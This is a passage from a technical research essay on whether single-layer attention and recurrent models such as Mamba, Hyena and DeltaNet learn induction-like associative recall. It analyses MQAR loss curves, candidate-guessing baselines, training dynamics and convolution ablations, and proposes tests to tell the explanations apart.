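Defenders of the two-layer account can reply that all these changes add composition in a different form. The sequential model is the clearest case, because its formula is that of a two-layer attention-only transformer without the normalisation.

The reply is also largely right about the other designs. A key filter or a smeared key acts like a previous-token head whose attention pattern the designer has fixed. It moves information from one position to the next before the main attention step. These models therefore mix tokens twice, once locally and once over the whole sequence, even though they have only one attention layer.

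The impossibility proofs are consistent with this. In the INDEX game that Sanford and colleagues use, smeared keys put one of Bob's tokens into each of Alice's keys, so she can no longer compute her part of the attention sum alone, and the proof fails at that step.

But accepting this reply means dropping part of the original claim. Induction needs the keys to contain the preceding token by the time the matching head uses them. A fixed shift with one trainable number per head can provide that, so induction does not need two *attention* layers or a first head that learns which position to attend to. Such a one-layer model can form an induction head under the attention-pattern definition but not under the two-head-circuit definition, so the two sides can agree on all the experiments and still answer the question differently.

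The recall studies with filters and shifted keys mostly report accuracy, so researchers still need to check whether the trained heads attend to the correct value. Fixed shifts may also be too simple for some of what induction heads do in large language models, such as matching words with similar meanings or the same word in another language. Xu and colleagues found no benefit from extending the shift to two or three earlier tokens in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but they measured training loss, not these abilities.

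The modified models could also help explain the sudden drop in plain one-layer attention's loss. A one-layer model with a causal key filter would be a closer comparison than a two-layer transformer. It could start from the same weights as the plain model and differ only in the filter. If the filtered model started to recall pairs at the same point in training as the plain model's loss fell, that drop could be a failed version of the same process.

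## Why the loss can fall while recall stays at chance

A plain one-layer model can greatly lower its loss on MQAR by learning which tokens could be the answer, even if it never learns which of them is correct. Suppose a sequence contains $K$ key-value pairs. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 8,192 tokens has a loss of $\ln 8192 \approx 9.01$ nats per query. If it spreads its probability over just the $K$ values in the context, its loss is $\ln K$, and a guess among those values is right with probability $1/K$.

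### Guessing among the values in the context

Okpekpe and Orvieto don't make this calculation, but it is simple to do for their four settings. The last two columns cover a model that can't tell keys from values and so has $2K$ candidates:

| Pairs | Loss, values only | Accuracy, values only | Loss, keys and values | Accuracy, keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 25% | 2.08 | 12.5% |
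| 8 | 2.08 | 12.5% | 2.77 | 6.25% |
| 16 | 2.77 | 6.25% | 3.47 | 3.1% |
| 64 | 4.16 | 1.6% | 4.85 | 0.8% |

Guessing among the values gives one correct answer per sequence on average, which is the result Okpekpe and Orvieto report for one-layer attention in every setting. A model that confused keys with values would average only half a correct answer per sequence. If the 2% accuracy in their ablation comes from the sequences with 64 pairs, it also fits guessing among the values better.

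These models should easily tell keys from values, because the two alternate in the standard layout and Okpekpe and Orvieto gave their attention models information about position. When keys and values have separate vocabularies, as in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, ruling out the 4,096 keys would lower the loss by only 0.69 nats, to 8.32, and leave accuracy close to zero.

The loss on a query splits into two parts. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct value and $m$ the total probability of all the values in the context:

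$$-\ln p \;=\; \underbrace{-\ln m}_{\text{finding the candidates}} \;+\; \underbrace{-\ln \frac{p}{m}}_{\text{choosing among them}}$$

With 16 pairs, finding the candidates removes 6.24 of the 9.01 nats, or 69%. The share is 85% with 4 pairs and 54% with 64 pairs. In all four settings, therefore, most of the possible improvement in the loss requires no recall.

A model that ignores which key is in the query cannot do better than $\ln K$. It must give the values the same probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ whichever of them is correct, and these add up to at most 1. Its average loss is therefore:

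$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} -\ln p_j \;\ge\; \ln K$$

The two sides are equal only if every value gets a probability of $1/K$. With 16 pairs, a test loss clearly below 2.77 nats would thus be evidence of some matching, even if accuracy had barely changed.

Okpekpe and Orvieto plot training curves for 16 pairs, with a loss axis from 0 to 10. If the one-layer transformer's loss falls from about 9 to about 2.8 at the sudden change, finding the candidates explains the whole fall. If it settles near 3.5, the model probably found the candidates but did not distinguish keys from values.

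The candidate-set account explains the final accuracy well, but it explains the bump only if the size of the change fits. The word "bump" gives some reason for doubt, because a fall of more than 6 nats would cover most of the axis. The model may instead have found the candidates very early in training, and the bump may have a different cause.

The same arithmetic roughly fits the model with two parallel heads in *1 layer induction heads and some research*, whose loss settled near 2.8 nats. The blocks were 16 to 48 tokens long, so the correct token was 15 to 47 positions back. If a head spread its attention evenly over those 33 positions and the model gave each token a probability equal to its share of the attention, the loss would be about 3.3 nats. This figure allows for short blocks, in which the correct token appears more than once in that range.

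The trained model did about half a nat better, so its attention probably wasn't spread evenly. Its induction score of about 0.06 was roughly twice the 1/33 expected from even attention. A probability of 0.06 on the correct token would give a loss of $-\ln 0.06 \approx 2.81$ nats, very close to the observed value. This is only a rough check, because output probabilities need not equal attention weights, but it suggests that copying from roughly the right region is enough to explain the loss.

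### How the loss can rise without a change in accuracy

The loss can also rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose that a model always favors one of 16 values, chosen without regard to the query, and gives it probability $q$. If the other 15 values share the rest equally, the average loss is:

$$L(q) = \frac{1}{16}(-\ln q) + \frac{15}{16}\left(-\ln\frac{1-q}{15}\right)$$

| Probability of the favored value | Average loss (nats) | Accuracy |
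|---|---|---|
| 6.25% (even guess) | 2.77 | 6.25% |
| 50% | 3.23 | 6.25% |
| 90% | 4.70 | 6.25% |
| 99% | 6.86 | 6.25% |
| 99.9% | 9.01 | 6.25% |

The model in the last row identifies all the candidates, but its loss is the same as that of a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary because it gives high probability to a wrong answer on 15 out of 16 queries. A final loss near 9 would therefore not by itself prove that a model had failed to identify the candidates.

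Overconfidence could also explain a loss that rises and then falls again. If a model became 90% confident in arbitrary values and later returned to an even guess, its loss would rise from 2.77 to 4.70 nats and come back down, while its accuracy stayed at 6.25%.

One possible cause of overconfidence is overfitting. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained for 50 epochs on the same 100,000 sequences. With 16 pairs per sequence, these contain 1.6 million answers if every key is queried once. Specifying one of 16 values takes 4 bits, so a model that can already narrow the answer to those 16 would need about 6.4 million bits to memorise every answer. The widest model's table of token vectors alone has $8{,}192 \times 2{,}048$, or about 16.8 million, entries. The model is therefore plausibly large enough to memorise the training set, though training may not lead it to do so.

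They also report that the one-layer transformer failed to fit its training set, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. But partial memorisation could raise the test loss. On a new sequence, the weights that encode training answers would sometimes make the model favour a value without evidence, and even 50% confidence in such values would add 0.46 nats.

The plot shows both training and test loss, so overfitting is fairly easy to recognise. If the model is finding the candidates, both losses should fall together, because this skill works equally well on new sequences. If it is overfitting, the training loss should keep falling while the test loss rises.

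Overfitting can also happen without much change in where a model attends. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained single-block transformers on datasets of different sizes. A model trained on only 600 samples still attended mainly to the two most important groups of positions, while the weights that processed the tokens fitted noise. A rise in the test loss is therefore weak evidence that the attention pattern has changed.

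Theory may help separate memorisation from more general learning in such small models. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves the training dynamics of a single linear attention head exactly for a finite number of examples. Linear attention omits the softmax, which makes the mathematics easier. The solution covers error on both training data and new data, but it would need to be extended to predict the MQAR curves.

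The learning rate is another possible cause of a temporary rise. Okpekpe and Orvieto increased it steadily over the first 10% of training. If the steps became too large for a while, the loss could jump and then recover without any new mechanism forming. The timing of the rise relative to the end of this warm-up would be a useful clue.

### Two-layer models often guess first too

Researchers have directly observed two-layer transformers, which can later form an induction head, guessing among the candidates. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained attention-only models to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two characters with their labels, then repeated one, and the model had to predict its label. There were five possible labels, and their assignment to characters changed from sequence to sequence.

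The loss first levelled off at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, with an accuracy of about 50%. Guessing at random among all five labels would give 20%, so the models had learned to choose between the two labels in the context, and they tended to give both equal weight. The loss then fell suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

Singh and colleagues also blocked the first-layer heads' direct path to the output while leaving the second layer's inputs unchanged. At the end of training this lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, but earlier in training the first-layer heads had helped lower the loss. A single layer of attention therefore provided at least part of the early improvement, though Singh and colleagues suggest skip-trigrams as the mechanism.

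Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, found the same order of events with more candidates. Each sequence contained eight items with their labels, drawn from 32 possible labels. Before the two-layer network could recall the correct label, it learned to pick a random label from the context, which raises the expected accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. Guessing evenly among all 32 labels gives a loss of 3.47 nats, and guessing evenly among the eight in the context gives 2.08 nats.

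Reddy tracked four quantities during training:

- how often the network predicted any label that was in the context;
- how much attention the queried item gave to all the labels together;
- how much attention each token gave to the token before it in the first layer;
- how much attention the queried item gave to the correct label in the second layer.

The first two rose during a slow early phase. The last two, which indicate an induction head, rose only at the abrupt transition to correct answers. The sequence was nearly the same for all six random seeds.

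Reddy tested whether the early phase, which looks like preparation for the induction head, was necessary. The test used a simplified model with three adjustable attention parameters, one of which let the queried item attend to labels more than to items. The abrupt transition still occurred with this parameter fixed at zero, so the model did not need to attend to labels in general before it could find the correct one. The three parameters that Muşat and colleagues isolated also formed an induction head without a separate mechanism for finding candidates.

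This weakens the "attempted induction head" account. Even if the one-layer transformer learned to attend to all the values during the sudden change, two-layer models may not need to. But learning to guess among the candidates overlaps with forming an induction head. Singh and colleagues traced the formation of induction heads to three gradually developing subcircuits, one of which copies labels to the output. A model that guesses among the candidates can use the same kind of copying.

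The comparison with Reddy's model is imperfect because that model's accuracy rose slowly while it learned to guess among the labels, whereas Okpekpe and Orvieto saw a sudden change. MQAR's much larger vocabulary might explain the difference, since narrowing 8,192 tokens to 16 candidates lowers the loss far more than narrowing 32 to 8, but no experiment has varied only the vocabulary size.

Guessing among the candidates lowers the loss less on some other tasks. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, the model predicts a vector of random numbers, and the loss is the squared error. In the plotted setting, seven vectors in the context could be the answer. Without matching, the best prediction is the average of the seven, which reduces the squared error by only one-seventh, ignoring noise. A large drop in this loss is therefore much better evidence of matching than a drop in cross-entropy on MQAR.

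In the models measured, which had 2 to 32 layers, the induction circuit formed as the loss dropped. There is no comparable evidence for the one-layer MQAR result.

Some behavior that resembles recall can develop separately from it. *Different simultaneous mechanisms for in-context recall have distinct learning dynamics* describes transformers that had to resume one of several sequences when given its label. They learned to predict the second item of a resumed sequence well before the first, because they could predict the second from the item just before it but had to use the label to find the first. A training curve that averaged the two would show progress on recall long before the models could use the labels.

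### Why the change can be sudden

Candidate guessing doesn't require a sudden change in any part of the model. A head's value and output matrices act one after the other, so its effect on the prediction depends on a product of weights. As a toy example, suppose that a head raises the logits of all 16 values by $ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are two weights. While these values still have little of the total probability, the loss is approximately:

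$$L \approx 9.01 - ab$$

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, and that effect depends on the other weight. If both start at 0.01, they grow as $0.01e^t$, where $t$ is training time in arbitrary units:

| Time | Each weight | Fall in the loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1.48 | 2.20 |

Both weights grow at a constant percentage rate, but the loss looks flat until about time 4 and then drops steeply. Once the values have most of the probability, further growth reduces the loss less, and the loss levels off near 2.77.

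Training in this example starts near a saddle point, where the loss is nearly flat but can still fall in some directions. Researchers call training that moves from one such point to the next *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reviews earlier work that found this behavior in deep linear networks, which learn different parts of a task at different rates. It warns that a sharp transition in the loss does not mean that any individual component changed abruptly, and that the link to realistic transformers is not fully established.

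Theory also suggests that copying should come before matching. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses attention models with very small initial weights. In the first stage, the weights that determine the output grow, while the query and key weights stay close to their initial size. If a head's output has almost no effect on the prediction, changing where the head attends has almost no effect either. The query and key weights therefore receive only small gradients until the head can copy something useful. The first stage lasts for a time proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the initial weights.

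*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) reaches a similar result for a simplified one-layer recall model. The model's input includes the previous token at each position, so it has the information it needs to match keys. Even so, its value matrix learns to copy tokens while its attention is still almost uniform. A plain one-layer transformer could also go through this copying stage, but it would lack the information for the matching stage that should follow.

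Both analyses use simplified models with zero or very small initial weights, so they don't prove that the MQAR transformer learned in this order. But they suggest that a model would naturally learn to guess among the candidates first, and that a plain layer would get stuck there.

Experiments on one-layer transformers confirm that sudden loss drops are common on tasks with no induction. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a model with one linear attention head to take 16 numbers, copy the first, and then output the sum of each adjacent pair, modulo 17. The correct attention pattern depends only on position, so the model never has to match one token with another.

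The model soon learned to copy the first number, but its overall loss stayed high for a while before suddenly falling. The share of its attention on the correct positions grew more gradually. It rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely changed, and eventually reached nearly 80%.

Gopalani and Hu then tested whether attention caused the delay. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 sped up learning, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 slowed it. The plateau disappeared when they gave the model a finished attention pattern at the start, but not when they gave it finished token vectors or a finished feed-forward network. They found similar behavior with softmax attention and with more heads and layers.

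These interventions are strong evidence that slow learning of attention can make a one-layer model's loss plateau and then suddenly drop. They don't directly explain the MQAR result, because accuracy in their task rose as the loss dropped, while recall in MQAR stayed at chance. But during the early plateau, the model had solved an easy part of the task and was still failing at the rest. Something similar could happen in MQAR, where the plain model might learn to guess among the values and never get further.

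Yüksel and colleagues found several such steps in models with a single transformer block. In their task, the next token depended on three groups of four earlier positions, with some groups more important than others. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one head had shifted its attention to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

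They confirmed these stages by comparing the model's predictions with those of simpler models that could see only the nearest 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions came close to those of each simpler model in turn. Similarly, Edelman and colleagues' transformers used token frequencies before they learned which tokens tended to follow which. Larger differences in importance between the groups made the stages, and the bumps in the loss curve, easier to tell apart.

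Similar patterns appear in quite different settings. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) proves that a one-layer model learning several regression tasks at once goes through a slow warm-up, in which each head gradually specializes in one task, before the loss falls faster. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a multi-layer BERT model to fill in missing entries of a matrix. The model at first copied the masked input, then suddenly began to predict the entries accurately. Sudden changes in the loss are thus common when training attention, and such a change alone is weak evidence of which mechanism has formed.

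Training may also end before a model finds the candidates, which would explain why Maitra's plain one-layer baseline did worse than guessing among the values. That model saw 128,000 training sequences, whereas each of Okpekpe and Orvieto's models processed 5 million, counting repeats. Maitra's baseline may still have been on the initial plateau, although the two set-ups differ in many other ways.

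### Tests that would separate the explanations

The most direct test is to plot the two parts of the loss separately. If the model is only finding the candidates, the total probability on the 16 values should rise from about 0.2% to nearly 100% during the sudden change, while the correct value's share of that total should stay near 1/16. If the model is learning to recall, that share should rise. The test requires only the model's output probabilities at a few points in training.

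The loss should be measured on the answers alone. In *Constant-Memory Recall*, the training loss was the sum of the error on every next token, the error on the answer and a measure of how closely an internal vector matched the target. Each pair occupied seven tokens, so a model could probably get better at predicting the regular parts of the sequence without learning any pairs. The transformer's final loss of 7.51 therefore can't be compared with the $\ln 32 \approx 3.47$ nats expected from guessing evenly among its 32 candidates.

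The accuracy measure in the same study has the opposite limitation. It detects recall well but can't detect candidate guessing, because it considers only the 32 possible answers in the sequence. Chance is 1/32 whether or not the model has learned to favor those tokens over the rest of the vocabulary.

The threshold for success must also depend on the number of candidates. *Constant-Memory Recall* requires three times the accuracy of guessing at random among the candidates, or about 9.4% with 32 pairs. *Phase Space Attention* (2026), which studies when a single attention layer acquires induction, uses a fixed threshold of 50%. That is strict for its repeated blocks of 192 to 288 tokens, but the models of Singh and colleagues could reach 50% by guessing between two labels.

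The number of correct answers in each sequence can also help show whether a model ignores the query. Such a model should give the same probabilities, and therefore the same top guess, for every query in a sequence. If every key is queried once, it will get exactly one answer right in each sequence. A model that guessed independently at random for each of 16 queries would get none right in about 36% of sequences. Okpekpe and Orvieto report only the average, which is one in both cases. Gopalani and Hu found that their model often repeated the same output during the plateau, so it may be worth counting the correct answers in each sequence.

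Attention scores need a suitable baseline. The induction score in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), like the prefix-matching score, averages the attention to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. In MQAR with four pairs, a head that spread its attention evenly over the values would score 0.25 on such a measure without favoring the correct one. Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the attention to the incorrect label from the attention to the correct one. With more than two candidates, researchers could subtract the average attention to the incorrect values, so that an even spread would score zero.

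Under either explanation, a plain first-layer head can't reach a high induction score because of the $1/K$ limit. Attention to the earlier copy of the key is therefore the more useful measurement, because the model can guess among the candidates without that attention rising.

A head's attention pattern also doesn't show what the head copies. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which looks for the training examples that promote induction heads, got worse results when it measured only prefix matching and ignored the value and output matrices. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that extra training on induction patterns made induction heads appear in earlier layers of two smaller language models, but the models ended up performing about as well as they did without it. Removing the strongest induction heads still hurt in-context learning more than removing random heads. Researchers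 should therefore remove the heads that change during the MQAR bump and check whether the loss returns to its earlier level.

Researchers could test the explanations without interpreting attention by swapping the queried key with another key in a trained model's context and leaving all the values in place. The model should switch to the other value if it recalls pairs, but give nearly the same probabilities if it guesses among the candidates.

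An even stronger test is to train a second one-layer transformer on data with no pairings to learn. For each query, the researchers would draw the correct answer at random from the values in the context, and redraw it each time the sequence appears. The lowest possible average loss would then be $\ln K$, and an induction head would not help the model reach it. If the loss still changed at the same step and by the same amount as in the original run, the change could not depend on learning to match keys with values. If the change disappeared, the pairings must have contributed to it, which would greatly strengthen the case for a partial induction mechanism.

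## Whether training curves separate attention models from recurrent ones

Okpekpe and Orvieto contrast the sudden change in the one-layer transformer's loss with the training curves of one-layer recurrent models. Hyena's loss falls steadily as its accuracy rises, until it solves the task. They say that H3 and RWKV, two other recurrent models, behave the same way, although they plot only Hyena, Mamba and attention. If attention learned in sudden steps and recurrence learned smoothly, the shape of a training curve might help identify the mechanism behind it.

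Mamba solves the task in one layer, but Okpekpe and Orvieto describe its training curve in incompatible ways. In the caption of their plot, they call the dynamics of both Hyena and Mamba smooth. In their discussion of the same plot, they say Mamba has "a significant loss bump" like the transformer's, and in the introduction they mention a steep rise in Mamba's accuracy that resembles the effect of induction heads. The bump and the steep rise could be the same event, but neither is consistent with smooth dynamics.

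### How a recurrent layer links a key to its value

Let $\mathbf{z}_i$ be an SSM's state after token $i$. With $F_i$, $W_i$ and $R_i$ for the matrices that control forgetting, writing and reading (usually called $A_i$, $B_i$ and $C_i$), the layer computes:

$$\mathbf{z}_i = F_i\,\mathbf{z}_{i-1} + W_i\,\mathbf{x}_i, \qquad \mathbf{y}_i = R_i\,\mathbf{z}_i + D_i\,\mathbf{x}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the input, $\mathbf{y}_i$ is the output, and $D_i$ passes the current input straight through. In Mamba, the matrices for forgetting, writing and reading depend on the current token. Substituting the first equation into itself turns each output into a weighted sum of the inputs, much like the output of an attention head. For three tokens, the weights are:

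$$M = \begin{pmatrix} R_1W_1 + D_1 & 0 & 0 \\ R_2F_2W_1 & R_2W_2 + D_2 & 0 \\ R_3F_3F_2W_1 & R_3F_3W_2 & R_3W_3 + D_3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Row $i$ contains the weights for the output at position $i$. Unlike softmax weights, they can be negative and need not add up to 1.

Without a convolution, each matrix depends only on the token at its own position. The weight on a value therefore depends on that value and the tokens after it, but not on the key before it. The state may still hold the key C when the value 7 arrives, but the layer writes the 7 the same way regardless of what the state holds.

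The forgetting matrices offer an indirect route, because later keys can change how much of an earlier value survives. A toy example can use the four two-pair sequences that no set of skip-trigrams could solve. Suppose that the state has two slots and that only values write to them. Every C multiplies the contents of the first slot by 0.1, and every new value replaces the contents of the second. At the final C, the layer reads 10 times the first slot minus half of the second:

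| Sequence | Weight on 7 | Weight on 6 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C 7 A 6 C | 1 | 0.5 | 7 |
| A 7 C 6 C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| C 6 A 7 C | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| A 6 C 7 C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7 |

The correct value gets the larger weight every time. In the second sequence, the 7 loses most of its weight because a C comes *after* it. So one recurrent layer can recall some pairs without a convolution. But this design needs a slot for every key the model may have to look up, and with many pairs, the first value after a C becomes hard to separate from the later ones.

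A short convolution makes the task much easier. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, describe a one-layer circuit whose filter covers two positions, so that each update can use the previous token as well as the current one. The layer writes each token under the key of the token before it. If the vectors were large enough to keep all tokens fully separate, the output at position $t$ would be:

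$$\mathbf{y}_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} \mathbf{x}_\tau\,(\mathbf{x}_{\tau-1} \cdot \mathbf{x}_t)$$

The product in brackets is 1 when the token before position $\tau$ equals the current token and 0 otherwise, which is the matching rule of an induction head. Koren and colleagues found the same structure in the weights of a trained model, where the queries interacted almost only with the stored previous token and the output came almost only from the stored current token.

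That model was a simplified Mamba without gating, nonlinearities or forgetting. It failed completely when the convolution was removed, as expected from the equations. Without anything to mark token order, the layer adds up the same terms however the keys and values are paired. The result doesn't settle whether full Mamba needs its convolution, because the simplified model also lacks the forgetting route.

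### Where trained models store the pairs

The interventions of Arora, Rathi and colleagues, which replaced a key and then restored the original vector at one position between the two layers, show how trained models differ inside. They compared attention with several alternatives. Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, and DeltaNet is a recurrent model that partly erases old entries in its state before writing new ones. At width 256, the average probability of the correct answer was:

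| Model | Original | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

In the attention and Based models, the first layer moved information about the key to the value, and the second layer retrieved it. In the three recurrent models, the first layer brought the answer to the query, so restoring the vector at the query was enough. Arora, Rathi and colleagues call this direct retrieval. It needs only one layer, and a one-layer Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy, slightly above the 91.25% of a two-layer Mamba of the same width.

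They first took direct retrieval as evidence that Mamba does not use induction, but changed their minds after examining its layers. In most of the Mamba models that had learned the task, the first layer's convolution carried information about each key two positions forward, to the next key. In the sequence A 6 I 9 C 7 P 1, information about C would move to P. Mamba's convolution filter normally covers four positions, so its output at P can combine C and 7. Only one of the ten successful models carried the information to the key's own value.

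Arora, Rathi and colleagues count this as induction because the layer joins a key to its value and then retrieves the result. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't fit the attention-pattern definition. The state-space step would read from the P, so a prefix-matching score that measures weight on the 7 would not detect it.

Neither description fully matches the training curves. Mamba and Hyena both retrieve directly, but Okpekpe and Orvieto report a bump for only one of them. Mamba and the two-layer transformer both use a two-stage process, although a single Mamba layer contains both stages.

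### Narrow learning-rate windows

Recurrent models are also much more sensitive than attention to the learning rate. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained attention, Hyena and Mamba over the same range of learning rates. Attention did well at most of them, while Hyena and Mamba had near-zero accuracy at most rates and near-perfect accuracy at a few.

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues had tested more widely spaced learning rates and missed some that worked. They had concluded that models built from gates and convolutions, such as Hyena, need a width proportional to the sequence length. With finer tuning, two-layer Mamba solved sequences much longer than its width. But tuning does not explain every limit, since Hyena still needed a width greater than the sequence length in the one-layer tests.

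Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, found a similar window in newer models. They trained one-layer models to recall from 32 pairs, with five seeds at each rate. One model was the official version of Mamba-2, a successor to Mamba. The other was Gated DeltaNet, which adds gradual forgetting to DeltaNet, with a short convolution in front:

| Learning rate | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet with convolution |
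|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| 0.003 | 95.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 60.6% | 33.0% |

At the highest rate, two of the five Mamba-2 runs and four of the five Gated DeltaNet runs collapsed. Testing only that rate would have put the two models in the wrong order.

In Okpekpe and Orvieto's one-layer tests, at widths up to 256, Mamba-2 was only slightly more stable than Mamba, while DeltaNet was about as stable as a transformer. They suggest the difference comes from how the models discard stored information. Mamba multiplies its state by a decay factor at every token. If the factor were 0.95, only about 0.004% of a stored pair would remain after 200 tokens, and the training signal for storing that pair would shrink by the same factor.

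DeltaNet instead multiplies its state by a matrix built from the current key:

$$I - \beta_i\,\mathbf{k}_i\mathbf{k}_i^{\top}$$

Here $\mathbf{k}_i$ is a key vector of length 1, and $\beta_i$ controls how much the model erases. The matrix shrinks whatever the state stores under that key and leaves anything stored under keys at right angles to it unchanged. An old pair and its training signal can therefore persist through a long stretch of unrelated tokens.

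The explanation is plausible but untested. The caption of the same comparison gives a different one, DeltaNet's larger state, and no experiment separates the two. Boesch and Wee also compared DeltaNet with and without decay, using 20 seeds each and no convolution. Average accuracy was similar, at 52% with decay and 56% without, but removing decay made the results less consistent. Individual runs ranged from 30% to 80% with decay and from 9% to 93% without it. Because they varied the seed rather than the learning rate, this is only indirect evidence against the proposed explanation.

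### Does Mamba need its convolution?

Arora, Rathi and colleagues found that Mamba fails at associative recall without its convolution, or with a convolution filter that covers only one position. Widening the filter to two positions made the task learnable. Okpekpe and Orvieto report that a one-layer Mamba without the convolution reached 98% accuracy, one percentage point below the full model. The one-layer model also scored 98% without its gating, and when they replaced the whole Mamba block with its state-space step and a feed-forward network.

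The two studies differ in many ways:

| | Arora, Rathi and colleagues | Okpekpe and Orvieto |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 1 |
| Widths | 16 to 256 | 64 to 2,048 |
| Pairs | 32 | 4 to 64 |
| Queries per sequence | 1 | Several |
| Epochs | 16 | 50 |
| Feed-forward network in Mamba | No | Yes |
| Keys and values | Separate vocabularies | Shared vocabulary |
| Result without convolution | Near zero | 98% |

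Depth can't explain the conflict, because the model with more layers is the one that failed. A second layer should make the convolution less important, since the first layer can pass information about each key to its neighbour. Arora, Rathi and colleagues saw this on their random-grammar task, where Mamba without convolutions learned a two-layer induction mechanism and reached 93.4% at width 256. The architecture can therefore build such a mechanism, so its failure on ordinary recall is more likely due to training than to limited expressive power, although memorisation may have helped on the grammar task.

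Width could matter a lot. Okpekpe and Orvieto count a model as successful if it reaches 95% "with any combination" of sequence length and width, which could mean every combination or just one. They do not give the width of the model that reached 98%. If it was 2,048, that model was eight times as wide as the largest one that failed, and its state was correspondingly larger. A larger state would help the forgetting route, which needs many slots. The feed-forward network could also help by decoding a state in which keys and values are only loosely linked.

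The amount of feedback differs even more. One query per sequence over 16 epochs gives about 1.6 million graded answers, while querying each of 16 pairs once per sequence over 50 epochs gives 80 million. The study that found failure used more weight updates, about 50,000 against roughly 20,000, so the length of training matters less than how many answers each update covers. More queries don't always help, however. On a different retrieval task, Boesch and Wee found that grading four queries per sequence instead of one gave no benefit on top of a better training schedule.

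Tuning is another possible explanation. Arora, Rathi and colleagues searched a wide range of learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.03. But they trained about 200 models per experiment, and their main comparison covered seven architectures at five widths. That leaves about six rates for each combination of architecture and width, with neighbouring rates roughly a factor of four apart. If the ablated Mamba models got a similar search, it could have missed a learning-rate window as narrow as the one Okpekpe and Orvieto describe.

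Boesch and Wee tested this possibility with one-layer models of width 32. On 32 pairs, tuning raised the accuracy of Gated DeltaNet without a convolution from 52% to 87%, so a single recurrent layer can recall many pairs without a convolution. Even with tuning, their own version of Mamba-2 reached at most 17% without the convolution. Always guessing the most common value in the sequence would score about 12%, because the 32 values came from only 26 tokens. With eight pairs, the same Mamba-2 model reached 58%, well above the roughly 22% from guessing.

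These results suggest that without its convolution, Mamba can recall a few pairs but needs far more capacity or better training to recall many. Two features of the experiment limit how far this generalizes. First, the experiment's version of Mamba-2 trained worse than the official one even with the convolution. Second, the model had to write each answer into a masked slot after the queried key, so the convolution could also carry the query into that slot, which isn't needed in ordinary MQAR.

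Research on language modelling also suggests that a convolution mainly supplies the previous token, and that other parts of a model can do the same. In *2Mamba2Furious* (2026), a study of linear attention, a filter covering two positions gave most of the improvement, and wider filters added little. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) reports that removing the convolution raised the perplexity of a 14.5-million-parameter Mamba-2 by 11%, or about 0.11 nats of loss. In a 12-layer model with 110 million parameters, the same change raised the loss by only about 0.004 nats, perhaps because the extra layers compensated.

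*Mamba-3* (2026) makes the convolution optional by adding bias terms and changing how the state updates. The new update uses a form of the trapezoidal rule, which combines the values at both ends of a step. Each update therefore includes the previous input directly, so the model can access the previous token even without the convolution.

The simplest way to resolve the conflict would be to start from the Mamba model that reached 98% and change one setting at a time towards the model that failed. Reducing the width to 256 and grading only one query per sequence would be the most informative first steps.

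### What a smooth curve can show

Built-in access to the previous token could also explain the smooth curves. Hyena contains a short convolution, H3 has a component that shifts earlier tokens forward, and RWKV blends each token with the one before it. These models therefore differ from plain attention in two ways at once, in their recurrence and in their built-in access to neighbouring tokens.

In a two-layer transformer, the second layer can't match keys until the first has learned to pass them along. A convolution mixes neighbouring tokens from the first training step, even with random weights, so a model with a convolution could learn to copy values and match keys at about the same time.

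If this is right, a one-layer transformer with a key filter should also learn smoothly, and Mamba without its convolution should learn less smoothly. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained both of these models but report only their final accuracy. If their training logs still exist, someone could use them to test both predictions without new runs.

The widths in the plot add another difference. Okpekpe and Orvieto show the narrowest recurrent models that solved the task, with widths of 64 for Mamba and 1,024 for Hyena, beside a transformer of width 2,048. Koren and colleagues provide a formula for how close such a Mamba is to its limit. For width $D$, state size $N$, $K$ pairs and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the probability of correct recall is approximately:

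$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{DN}{aK+N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

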